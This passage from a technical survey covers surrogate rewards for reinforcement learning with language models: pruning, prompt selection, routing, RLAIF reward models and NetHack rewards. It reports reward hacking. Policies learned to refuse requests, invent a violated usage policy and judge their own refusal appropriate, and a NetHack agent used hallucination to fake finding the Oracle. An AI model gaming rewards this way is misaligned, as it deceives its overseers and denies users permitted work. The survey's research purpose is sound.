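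These baselines remove different kinds of parts, so the table does not show how much the learned policy itself helps. A closer comparison used LLM-Pruner with the layer ratios of OWL and AlphaPruning, two of the methods whose importance formulas the agent can choose. Over 18 pruning ratios between 20 and 40 percent on LLaMA2-7B, PPF's perplexity was on average 33.4 percent lower than with plain LLM-Pruner, 10.39 percent lower than with OWL's ratios, and only 2.59 percent lower than with AlphaPruning's. OWL and AlphaPruning also kept their original scaling factors, which may not suit every pruning ratio. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from pruning layers unequally with a good formula, and the agent adds a little more.

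An agent can also learn to prune without a surrogate. *FastForward Pruning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses PPO with measured perplexity, starting with a few text samples per measurement and adding more as training progresses. The search took 6.13 GPU-hours for 20 percent pruning of the original LLaMA-7B. On LLaMA2-7B at 20 percent, the method reached a perplexity of 7.54 before any adjustment of the remaining weights, compared with 9.77 for PPF. The two systems use different rules to choose channels, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of reward is better, but measured rewards do look practical for this task.

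### Predicting whether a prompt will work

The wording of a prompt can determine whether a language model solves a problem, and the best wording varies from question to question. *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) proposed an early method for choosing a prompt for each question without running the language model on every option.

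They start with records of the kind that researchers already produce when they test prompts on a standard set of questions. Each record contains a question, a prompt, and a 1 or 0 for whether the model answered correctly. Six prompts supplied the training data for arithmetic problems:

1. State the answer directly.
2. Think step by step.
3. Work step by step to be sure of the right answer, a wording that an automatic search discovered.
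4. Break the question into smaller questions and solve each one.
5. Imagine three experts who share one step at a time and drop out if they notice a mistake.
6. Have three experts discuss the question and check the result.

An existing language model converts the question and the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These are the input to XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each one correcting errors left by the trees before it. Sun and colleagues found that this worked much better than a neural network. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

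L = −average of [ r·log σ(z) + (1 − r)·log(1 − σ(z)) ]

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, z is the combined output of the trees, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts that output into a probability. If the surrogate predicts an 80 percent chance of success, the loss is 0.22 when the answer turns out to be right and 1.61 when it is wrong.

For a new question, Prompt-OIRL scores N candidate prompts and sends only the highest-scoring one to the language model, a method called best-of-N selection. Despite its name, Prompt-OIRL uses no reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning normally infers a reward from examples of behavior, but here every record already includes the reward, so fitting the surrogate is ordinary classification. Sun and colleagues mention that a designer could train a policy on the surrogate's predictions, but they leave that for later work.

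### Gains and cost per question

Sun and colleagues tested Prompt-OIRL with GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA2-7B-chat and TigerBot-13B-chat on three sets of arithmetic problems. When the training records came from only one prompt, Prompt-OIRL did 24.3 percent better than always using that prompt. But it could also choose from prompts held out of training, so some of this gain may come from having better prompts available.

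With records from several prompts, the gain was 8.8 percent over always using the prompt with the best average result in training. This baseline is stronger because it uses the records to pick a good prompt. When the surrogate could choose only among the training prompts, it came within 1.8 percent of the full method, so most of the gain came from matching known prompts to questions rather than from the extra prompts. The surrogate was generally less accurate on prompts it had not seen, which fits this result.

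The cost comparison uses a method in which the language model answers with every prompt and then judges each of its own answers. These are the costs for one question, with the LLaMA2 figures converted from GPU-hours:

| Prompts to choose from | GPT-3.5, self-judging | GPT-3.5, Prompt-OIRL | LLaMA2-7B, self-judging | LLaMA2-7B, Prompt-OIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.00093 | $0.00040 | 12 seconds | 5 seconds |
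| 6 | $0.00558 | $0.00041 | 70 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 110 | $0.10237 | $0.00062 | 21 minutes | 5 seconds |

Self-judging needs two calls to the language model per prompt, while Prompt-OIRL needs one call in total. With 110 prompts and GPT-3.5, Prompt-OIRL is about 165 times cheaper. Always using one fixed prompt would also take only one call, so Prompt-OIRL's advantage over that simpler approach is higher accuracy.

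### Later work on prompts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing How to Edit*, replace the embeddings and trees with a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter language model that reads the question and prompt directly. They ran each of 11,530 prompts ten times and trained the model to predict whether more than half of the answers would be correct. It was right 83.7 percent of the time. It also predicts four measures of prompt quality, such as how consistent the answers will be, and the system uses these to decide how to edit a prompt that is likely to fail. This surrogate is much larger than the others here, but it needs only one pass, while the true evaluator generates ten full answers.

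Records from everyday use can mislead a surrogate. Suppose people used prompt A mostly on easy questions and got 90 percent right, and used prompt B mostly on hard ones and got 60 percent right. A surrogate may learn that A is better even if the two would do equally well on the same questions. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Causal Prompt Optimization, that tries to separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the question and uses the estimated effect to search for better prompts. When the researchers substituted an ordinary predictor, performance fell substantially, most of all on hard questions. The original Prompt-OIRL data should have less of this problem, because every training prompt was paired with the same questions.

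Neither system uses its predictions as the reward for training a policy with reinforcement learning. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts, but the reward is the measured accuracy of the model that receives the prompts.

### Policies trained on a predictor

The closest successor to PPF compresses image classifiers, not language models. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Compression (HiReLC)* (Baghdadi, Belhamidi and colleagues, 2026) combines pruning with quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. One group of agents sets a size budget for each block of the network, and another chooses the details within the block. Both groups are trained with PPO and A2C. An MLP predicts the compressed network's accuracy after fine-tuning, and this prediction is one term in the reward for the agents that work within blocks.

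The surrogate's contribution is hard to see in the results. Its mean absolute error was 15.20 percent on the network ResNet18, which lost only 4.22 percentage points of accuracy in the end, and 10.37 percent on MobileNetV2, which lost 5.62 points. On the image model DeiT-Small the error was 3.57 percent, but the surrogate was active only in the fourth round of training, and the best result had come in the third. The four other main experiments never used the surrogate and instead directly compared the original and compressed networks' outputs on a few batches of images. Baghdadi and colleagues describe the surrogate as a coarse signal, and they measured the accuracy of every final network.

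In work on quantizing language models, the surrogate usually guides a search. In *AMQ*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) chose 2, 3 or 4 bits for each of the 224 weight matrices in LLaMA2-7B, which allows about 10^106 combinations. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence of 10,250 combinations and used the surrogate to predict it for more than 800,000. An evolutionary algorithm proposed new candidates by repeatedly combining and altering the best ones. After each round, they measured the most promising candidates and retrained the surrogate.

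*WINDQuant* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) trains a PPO policy to assign bits, but it measures perplexity directly instead of using a surrogate. For an eight-billion-parameter model, each episode contains about 3,584 decisions and ends with one perplexity measurement on 64 short texts. A run of 100 episodes needs only about 100 measurements, so a surrogate would save little.

Model routing, or choosing a language model for each request, resembles prompt selection. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) reports that the average reward a model will earn on a prompt is easy to predict before the model runs. *MTRouter* (2026) extends the idea to multi-turn conversations. Its surrogate learned from 29,693 recorded conversations, which cost about $1,620 to collect. At each turn, the router picks the model with the best predicted final outcome. Like Prompt-OIRL,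 it has few enough options to score them all, so it needs no separate policy.

*Response-Informed Value Estimation for Cost-Aware Multi-Turn LLM Routing* (2026) comes closer to reinforcement learning. It learns from recorded conversations to estimate the total future reward of choosing each model, then refines the router through a limited number of new conversations. Its network predicts that total but does not replace the reward for a single step. *Router-R1* (2025) trains a router with ordinary reinforcement learning, calling the candidate models and checking their answers.

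### What goes into the surrogate

| System | Input | Predicted result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer splitting | Noise, fading and split point | Perplexity | Reward for PPO |
| PPF | 32 × 32 mask of attention heads | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Reward for DDPG |
| HiReLC | Five numbers per weight matrix | Accuracy | Part of the reward for PPO and A2C |
| AMQ | Number of bits per weight matrix | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Evolutionary search |
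| Prompt-OIRL | Embeddings of question and prompt | Chance of a correct answer | Best-of-N selection |

A few numbers are enough to describe a configuration when all configurations vary in the same few ways. A mask can show which weights were removed, but not how they interacted with the rest. An embedding can represent a new prompt, but it may barely change after a small edit that changes the answer, such as removing the word "not."

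Adding the right input can help more than making the surrogate more complex. *Which Signal Should Select a Compressed LLM?* (2026) tested several surrogates that predict the KL divergence caused by replacing blocks of a language model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a simple surrogate that adds up the effect of each replacement had a median error of 19.3 percent. Adding interactions between pairs of blocks did not help (21.0 percent). Adding the number of replaced blocks of each type instead cut the error to 11.9 percent, and adding both cut it to 6.9 percent.

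Most of these surrogates work for only one language model, because their input doesn't describe the model. The same mask could do very different damage to LLaMA2-7B and to another model with 32 layers and 32 heads, so PPF needs new evaluation records for each. *ACSeL* (2026), another quantization system, includes model size among its inputs, so the designer can reuse one simple linear surrogate across model sizes.

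## Can a small model stand in for a language model that judges text?

Unlike perplexity, the quality of a summary can't be calculated with a formula. A designer can instead have an LLM judge compare summaries, then train a smaller model, called a reward model, to predict the judge's verdicts.

The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with an LLM judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) estimated that comparing two summaries cost about $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human.

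### From verdicts to rewards

For summaries of Reddit posts, the procedure of Lee and colleagues had four steps:

1. Collect pairs of responses to the same prompt. They used an existing set of 92,000 pairs of summaries.
2. Ask the large model which response is better, and record the probabilities it assigns to the answers "1" and "2". Judges often favor whichever response comes first or second, so ask again with the order reversed and average the results. If response A gets 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, its label is 0.6.
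3. Train the reward model to give each response a score, so that the differences between scores match the labels.
4. Train the policy with reinforcement learning on these scores, with a small penalty for its KL divergence from the starting policy.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into the probability that A wins:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

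Training minimizes the same cross-entropy loss as in Prompt-OIRL, with the judge's label p in place of the 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer:

L = −average of [ p·log P(A beats B) + (1 − p)·log P(B beats A) ]

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that A wins is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if it chose B. With a label of 0.6, the loss is 0.71, and training would shrink the difference toward 0.41, where the predicted probability is 0.6.

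Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and their spread depends on how decisive the labels are. A designer who subtracts a penalty from the reward, as in layer splitting, may have to choose a new weight λ for it each time they retrain the reward model.

In the main experiment, the judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, and both the policy and the reward model started from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. In 71 percent of comparisons, human evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to those of the starting model. A policy trained on human labels was preferred 73 percent of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and adjusting for length lowered the figures to 59 and 61 percent.

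### Calling the judge for every reward

The designer can also skip the reward model and have the judge score each response during training, which Lee and colleagues call direct-RLAIF. The judge assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average score weighted by those probabilities, rescaled to the range from −1 to 1. If scores of 6, 7 and 8 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 7.1 and the reward is about 0.36.

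Direct scoring produced better summaries than a reward model that had learned from the same judge. Evaluators preferred the direct policy's summaries to the starting model's 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the policy trained with the reward model. When evaluators compared the two policies with each other, they chose the direct policy's summaries 60 percent of the time, or 56 percent after adjustment for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model loses some of the judge's information and also becomes stale as the policy's responses drift away from those in the training pairs. The judge's task may matter too, since it compared pairs to train the reward model but gave scores in direct scoring.

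A surrogate is usually trained because the judge is much larger, but in this comparison the judge was PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the reward model, so replacing it saved little or no computation per response. The larger model was a better judge, agreeing with human preferences on 78.0 percent of summary pairs, compared with 62.7 percent for XS. With a reward model, the designer can run the large judge once for each training pair and never during reinforcement learning. This approach achieved 71 percent in the main experiment, no better than the 74 percent from calling the small judge directly, although Lee and colleagues do not report a head-to-head test of those two policies.

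In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the size gap is much wider. The true evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The surrogates were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 164,000 of these scores. Training a single policy for the full 1,200 steps requires scores for at least 1.2 million responses, so using gpt-oss-120b directly would have taken at least seven times as many of its scores.

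Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of small judge. One gave a score immediately. The other learned from the large judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and wrote out its own reasoning before scoring. On a fixed set of test responses, the two kinds agreed with the large judge at rates that differed much less than the results of the policies trained on them. Policies trained with the immediate scorers eventually got worse scores from the large judge even as their surrogate reward rose, while those trained with the reasoning judges got very high scores from it.

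The policies got those high scores by learning to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. One policy, trained from the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time on a creative writing test with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The same responses fooled gpt-oss-120b, so calling it for every reward would probably not have prevented this.

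The reasoning judges also needed a lot of compute for surrogates. They could write up to 4,096 tokens per verdict, and Liu and colleagues ran them on 32 GPUs by default, as many as they used to train the policy. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

Whole-number scores can cause a further problem when the designer calls a judge directly. Liu and colleagues trained their policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If eight responses all get a 7, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge gives tied rewards, along with the performance of the trained policy. Reward models rarely produce exact ties. Neither do probability-weighted scores, which Liu and colleagues used for this reason. But GRPO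 also divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, so if eight responses score between 7.10 and 7.12, it magnifies differences that may be only noise.

### Replacing the judge's labels with programs

Labeling the training pairs can itself be expensive. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) reduce this expense by having a language model write programs that judge the pairs, instead of having it judge each pair itself. Their system, PAJAMA, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 80 short Python programs based on ten criteria, such as relevance, readability and logical coherence. The programs rely on simple features of the text, such as word overlap and sentence length. PAJAMA keeps the programs that do best on a small labeled set and combines their votes, giving more weight to the programs it estimates to be more accurate.

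Huang and colleagues used the programs to relabel 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Prometheus and JudgeLM, which already had labels from GPT-4. They then trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on each set of labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. RewardBench is a separate test of whether the reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

| | Prometheus, GPT-4 labels | Prometheus, program labels | JudgeLM, GPT-4 labels | JudgeLM, program labels |
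|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling cost | $363.97 | $7.21 | $296.37 | $6.49 |
| Accuracy on the same dataset | 97.23% | 92.20% | 90.24% | 82.79% |
| RewardBench average | 52.23% | 55.83% | 57.52% | 61.57% |

On Prometheus, the programs cut the labeling cost by a factor of about 50. Their cost is fixed, while GPT-4 costs about 1.8 cents per pair, so the programs are cheaper above about 400 pairs. A less expensive judge than GPT-4 would narrow the gap. The saving applies only to the labels, since training and running the reward model costs the same either way.

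GPT-4 also supplied the test labels for both datasets, so the 92.20 percent accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4, which gives an advantage to a model trained on GPT-4's own labels. Still, the programs agreed with GPT-4 on only 88.78 percent of Prometheus pairs, so the reward model did better than the programs that labeled its training data. This can happen when random errors in the labels average out.

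On RewardBench, training on program labels gave the better average for both datasets, but none of these reward models is strong, since guessing would score 50 percent. On the hard chat questions, the model trained on program labels from Prometheus got 30.04 percent, compared with 38.82 percent for the one trained on GPT-4 labels. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the system, reports the opposite pattern, with the programs doing better on hard chat questions and the language model's labels doing better on ordinary chat and reasoning. So the results by category seem to depend heavily on the particular programs and labels.

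Huang and colleagues showed that programs can supply cheap labels for a reward model, but they did not train a policy on any of these reward models, so their results do not show that the models would make good rewards. Accuracy alone would not show this either, because Lee and colleagues found that the more accurate of two reward models (77.9 against 74.2 percent) led to the worse policy. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a test that falls between a benchmark and a full training run. Each judge picks the best of eight responses from a policy in a knockout tournament, and a separate evaluation then checks the winners. This tests the judge on the kind of text it would have to reward, but the policy is not trained during the test, so it cannot adapt to the judge's mistakes.

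### Rewards for agents in games

Language models can also judge what an agent does. Many games and simulated worlds give a reward only when the agent completes a task, so an agent that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. A language model can often recognize progress, such as opening a door, long before the task is complete.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Preferences*, tested this idea in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one task the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, and in another it has to find a gap in a strip of lava. Their system, LLM4PG, uses fixed rules to describe each attempt in words, for example that the agent reached the gate in 500 steps and dropped the key 67 times. A language model, Mixtral 8x7B or Qwen-max, then picks the better of two attempts. A two-layer neural network learns from these choices to score an attempt using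 three or four numbers, such as success, steps taken and key drops. The network's training uses the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty that keeps the scores small. PPO then trains the agent on one score per attempt. Shen and colleagues do not report how many labels they used.

On the key task, the agent's performance leveled off after about 50,000 steps with the learned reward and after more than twice as many with the original reward. On the lava task, LLM4PG did better than both the original reward, which never taught the agent to succeed reliably, and a hand-written reward, which sometimes did even worse. But the hand-written reward was a weak baseline because it penalized each failure by the number of steps taken, so an agent that fell into the lava at once lost less than one that explored and ran out of time. The network's inputs already included whether the agent had crossed the lava,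 so a person could have simply added points for crossing.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to NetHack, a dungeon game too complex to summarize in four numbers. The game displays a text message, such as "You find a hidden passage," on about 10 to 20 percent of screens. Llama 2 70B compared 500,000 pairs of messages, and a small convolutional network learned to score a message from its characters. *Motif* set the lower half of the scores to zero and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game, so a second appearance earned an eighth of the reward. Without this division, the agent got stuck chasing objects it could not use.

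An agent trained only on this learned reward got a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself, and combining the two rewards worked better still. The score-trained agent rushed down the dungeon for quick points before it was strong enough, while the learned reward encouraged exploration and survival. On two tasks that required reaching deeper levels, agents trained on the combined reward made significant progress, while agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded.

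In another task the agent had to find a character called the Oracle, and with the combined reward it succeeded about 30 percent of the time. But the agent usually stayed on the first level, ate a hallucinogenic monster and waited until another creature looked like the Oracle. When Klissarov and colleagues counted only successes without hallucination, the agent still sometimes reached the real Oracle, but less often.

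Motif needs a varied collection of messages before training begins. Its collection came from agents that had already played for a billion steps with the game score as their reward. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduces ONI, a system that doesn't need messages collected in advance. While the agent plays, LLaMA-3.1-8B runs on a separate GPU and labels the newest messages as helpful or unhelpful. It labeled about 810,000 messages during two billion game steps, or 0.04 percent of the steps. At that rate, labeling every step would take more than five years, although not every step needs a new label, because many screens have no message and many messages repeat.

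Because messages repeat, Zheng and colleagues could test whether a learned reward model was necessary. One version of ONI stored the labels in a table and gave no reward for unlabeled messages. Another trained a neural network to predict the label, and it performed consistently but modestly better. When they kept only 1 percent of the labels, the table's performance fell sharply while the network's stayed about the same. A third version, which ranked pairs of messages as Motif does, did not significantly improve on helpful-or-unhelpful labels.

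The version with the network matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle, and it clearly beat training on the game's own reward when that reward was rare. A simpler method, which compares the words in a message with the words in the goal and needs no language-model labels, did about as well on these tasks but failed when the goal was more complicated. Under this method, agents told to collect gold without killing monsters behaved almost the same as agents told to do the opposite, whereas ONI's agents adjusted their behavior to the goal.

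### What differs from predicting perplexity

The surrogates for layer splitting and pruning had inputs with a fixed form. A judge's input can be any text, so the reward model usually has to be a language model too. The smallest reward model in the experiments on written responses had more than a billion parameters, and even a model of that size saves much less computation than the small network that replaced LLaMA2-7B. NetHack is an intermediate case where a small network was enough, because the game's messages are short and all come from one source.

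Open-ended inputs also make the policy's choices harder to anticipate. A layer-splitting policy has only 32 layers to choose from, but a policy that writes text can produce responses unlike anything in the training pairs, such as an invented usage policy. Periodically training a new reward model on fresh responses would help, but Lee and colleagues consider this slow. ONI's labels stay current because they come from the agent's latest experience.

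The third difference is that the judge can be wrong, because its verdict is an estimate of quality, whereas perplexity is defined by its formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with an AI's estimate of that probability. Any bias in the estimate can carry over into the policy, and the reward model adds its own errors.

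Some biases are easy to detect. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position both times in 56 percent of cases, and PaLM 2 Large did so in 18 percent. Averaging over both orders removes much of this effect, and PAJAMA's programs avoid it entirely because they score each response separately. But when Huang and colleagues added headings, bullet points and emojis to one of two equally good answers, the programs' verdict changed in 23 percent of cases. After a coding agent edited the programs to correct such biases, the verdict still changed in 14 percent.

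The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Klissarov and colleagues rewrote Motif's prompt without changing its meaning and trained a new agent on the resulting labels. The new agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle instead of relying on hallucinations. On the ordinary score task, the two prompts worked about equally well, so a designer who tested only that task would have missed the difference.

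## How much data does the surrogate need, and where should it come from?

Chen and colleagues collected 9,718 evaluation records for a surrogate with three inputs, while Ma and colleagues collected only 775 for a surrogate with 1,024 inputs. The number of records alone is a poor guide to whether there is enough data, because the records also have to cover the inputs the policy will produce. An agent with few choices may need only a few hundred records, even if each input looks complicated.

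### Coverage in the main examples

There are 2^1,024 possible masks in PPF, but the agent can reach very few of them. Ma and colleagues built their dataset by varying the target ratio, the scaling factor and the importance formula, which together determine the mask. They used 25 ratios (10 to 70 percent in steps of 2.5 points), 11 scaling factors (0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05) and three formulas, which gives 825 combinations.

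A scaling factor of zero prunes every layer equally, whichever formula the agent picks, so three of the combinations at each ratio produce the same mask. Removing the duplicates leaves 25 × (10 × 3 + 1) = 775 masks, exactly the size of the dataset. Ma and colleagues do not explain the number, but they probably measured the whole grid.

The agent therefore always stays close to a measured mask. Any target between 20 and 40 percent is within 1.25 percentage points of a ratio on the grid, and any scaling factor is within 0.025 of a measured one. The surrogate mostly interpolates between neighboring measurements, which is much easier than predicting the effect of an arbitrary mask.

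In layer splitting, the surrogate's three inputs are the split layer and two continuous values, noise level and fading shape. If Chen and colleagues had spread their records evenly over all 32 layers, each split would have about 300, enough for 17 noise levels combined with 17 fading shapes. But training episodes start between layers 1 and 10 and last five steps, so an agent that moves one layer at a time can't get past layer 15. Spread over only those 15 layers, the same records would give each split about 650. A designer can work out the reachable inputs this way without running the language model, but should allow for the finished policy taking more steps in use than in training.

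The Prompt-OIRL data of Sun and colleagues cover questions much better than prompts. Every question appears with each of the six training prompts, so adding questions produces many more records but no new prompts. Sun and colleagues varied the number of training prompts and tested the surrogate on new questions, using both the training prompts and ten others. These are averages over three language models and two of the question sets, MAWPS and SVAMP:

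| Prompts in the training data | Accuracy on those prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 69.7% |

Training on extra prompts made almost no difference for prompts already in the surrogate's training data and helped modestly with new ones. On the third question set, GSM8K, the extra prompts did not reliably help, and for LLaMA2-7B, accuracy on new prompts fell from 74.7 to 64.7 percent. Five prompts are still a very small sample, so a surrogate used to reward a policy that writes its own prompts would need to be trained on a much wider variety.

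### What should the surrogate predict?

Perplexity is an awkward target when some configurations ruin the model, as happened with PPF's pruned models. The worst configurations dominate the squared error, but the agent mainly needs to tell the good ones apart.

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 8 before pruning, and three pruned versions have perplexities of 10, 12 and 4,000. Surrogate A predicts 12, 10 and 4,000, so it picks the wrong version as the best. Surrogate B predicts 10, 12 and 3,900, so it gets the order right. Their mean squared errors depend on the target:

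| Target | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.7 | 3,333 |
| Logarithm of perplexity | 0.022 | 0.0002 |
| 1 − 8/perplexity | 0.012 | less than 0.00000001 |

A looks more than a thousand times better than B on raw perplexity, because B's error of 100 on a useless model outweighs all the other errors. Taking the logarithm makes B look about a hundred times better, because a 20 percent error then counts equally at perplexities of 10 and 4,000.

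The last target is a simple bounded measure that is 0 for the original model and approaches 1 as the model gets worse. Ma and colleagues' Jensen-Shannon divergence is also bounded. Bounding the target makes bad configurations hard to tell apart. Perplexities of 400 and 4,000 give 0.98 and 0.998, so an agent that starts from a badly degraded model gets little indication of which changes would help.

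The logarithm causes a different problem if the reward still uses perplexity itself. Suppose a configuration has a perplexity of 6 on half of its runs and 24 on the other half. The average is 15, but a surrogate trained on logarithms learns the average logarithm, which corresponds to a perplexity of 12. The surrogate would make erratic configurations look better than they are. Averaging several measurements before taking the logarithm reduces this bias. The designer could also put the logarithm in the true reward, but that changes the goal, because a rise in perplexity from 5 to 10 would then lower the reward as much as a rise from 500 to 1,000.

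Another option is to measure the original model's loss once and predict only how much compression will raise it. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with simple formulas. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, measured in nats per token on reference answers to mathematics, coding and question-answering problems.

The effect of pruning is predicted separately for each kind of problem because it can differ greatly between them. Removing 30 percent of Qwen3-4B's weights left its mathematics loss unchanged and lowered its question-answering loss by 0.79 nats. The same amount of pruning raised Gemma-3-27B's mathematics and question-answering losses by 4.04 and 3.59 nats, respectively. A surrogate trained on one kind of text may therefore make wrong predictions about another.

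### Repeated measurements

When the true evaluator's results are noisy, measuring new configurations is usually more useful for training the surrogate than measuring one configuration several times. Fitting the surrogate already averages out noise across similar configurations.

Repeated measurements are more valuable in the test data. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the surrogate's typical error is 0.2. Tested against single measurements, the surrogate would appear to have an error of √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.54, nearly all of it from noise. Averaging 25 measurements for each test result would reduce the noise to 0.1 and the apparent error to about 0.22. Repeats are also needed when the reward has a threshold, because the designer needs to know how often a configuration crosses it.

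Chen and colleagues may have needed few repeated measurements because their simulated radio link drops numbers in the activation array independently of one another. They describe WikiText-2 as 4,355 sentences of about 20 words, and each token has 4,096 numbers, so one measurement on the whole set would average over roughly 350 million random draws. A real link loses many numbers at once when a packet fails, so repeated measurements would probably vary more.

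### Should records come from a planned sample or from the agent?

The designer can choose the records before training, as Ma and colleagues did with their grid, or take them from an agent's experience. Records chosen in advance cover the range of configurations more evenly, but many of them may describe configurations that no sensible policy would choose.

Ghasemloo and colleagues describe both approaches and test the second in their simulated call center. Every half hour, an agent decides which experts should serve customers and which should do back-office work. The reward includes penalties for long waits, abandoned calls and overworked experts. Ghasemloo and colleagues first trained an agent in the simulation and used 200 simulated runs to train the surrogate. Then they trained a new agent from scratch in the surrogate and finished its training in the simulation. Finally, they changed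 the reward and trained again with the same surrogate. The table gives the time until the reward stabilized:

| | Simulation only | Surrogate first |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 80 runs, 116 seconds | 10 seconds in the surrogate, then fewer than 5 runs |
| Changed reward | 130 runs, 208 seconds | 10 seconds in the surrogate, then 55 runs, 90 seconds in total |

Training the surrogate took another 27 seconds, and the times also leave out the 200 runs that supplied its data.

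The old records were still useful after the reward changed because the surrogate predicts waiting times and the other quantities used to calculate it. But the new agent needed 55 simulation runs instead of fewer than five. This may be because the records came from an agent trained on the old reward, so they included too few of the situations that mattered under the new one.

The surrogate's errors may also have mattered more under the new reward. Its typical error in waiting time was about 1. The original reward penalized waits above 2 by 10 points and waits above 4 by 40. For one customer group, the new reward lowered these limits to 1 and 2 and raised the penalties to 100 and 1,200. An error of 1 could easily put a wait on the wrong side of a limit and change the reward by much more than before. Ghasemloo and colleagues did not separate these explanations or test a surrogate trained on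 a planned sample, so their experiment does not show which source of data is better.

A sensible compromise is to start with a broad sample, then add records close to what the policy chooses as it improves, refitting the surrogate as training continues.

### Choosing which inputs to label

A designer often has far more unlabeled inputs than the true evaluator can process. *Active learning* uses the current surrogate to choose which ones to label next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two versions for pairwise comparisons. One picks the whole batch expected to reveal the most about the reward model's parameters, and the other picks the comparisons the current model is most uncertain about.

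Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison is more informative when its outcome is less certain. If A beats B with probability p, the information one verdict provides about the difference between their scores is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.95, so one comparison at p = 0.5 provides about as much information as five at p = 0.95.

Choosing labels by uncertainty alone can waste them, though. Two terrible responses may be hard to rank, but a good policy would never produce either. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) introduces SURE, a method for choosing which rewards to label in a fixed set of recorded experience. It favors labels that would reduce the surrogate's uncertainty in places that promising policies are likely to reach. Across several tasks and learning algorithms, SURE consistently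 made better use of its labels, while the competing methods did best mainly in situations that suited their biases. The paper's analysis also shows that when the recorded experience is fixed, choosing labels well reduces only the part of the possible regret that comes from uncertainty about rewards, so it cannot make up for missing experience.

### What do more comparisons buy?

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the attainable gain in a policy's true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Here M is the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the surrogate, and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

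Their mathematical model treats the problem as choosing from a huge collection of responses. Each response has an independent true reward, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses suitable. Someone picks M pairs without knowing the rewards, and the true evaluator chooses the better response in each pair. The policy can use these verdicts to select a suitable response. Compared with a policy that knows nothing about the rewards, its average gain is at most

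σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The intuition is that the best of N random draws from a bell curve is, for large N, about σ·√(2 log N) above the average. Choosing the best of N responses gives a KL divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, so a budget of K limits the choice to roughly e^K responses. M also sets a limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons give no information about the others, so picking one of those gives an average reward.

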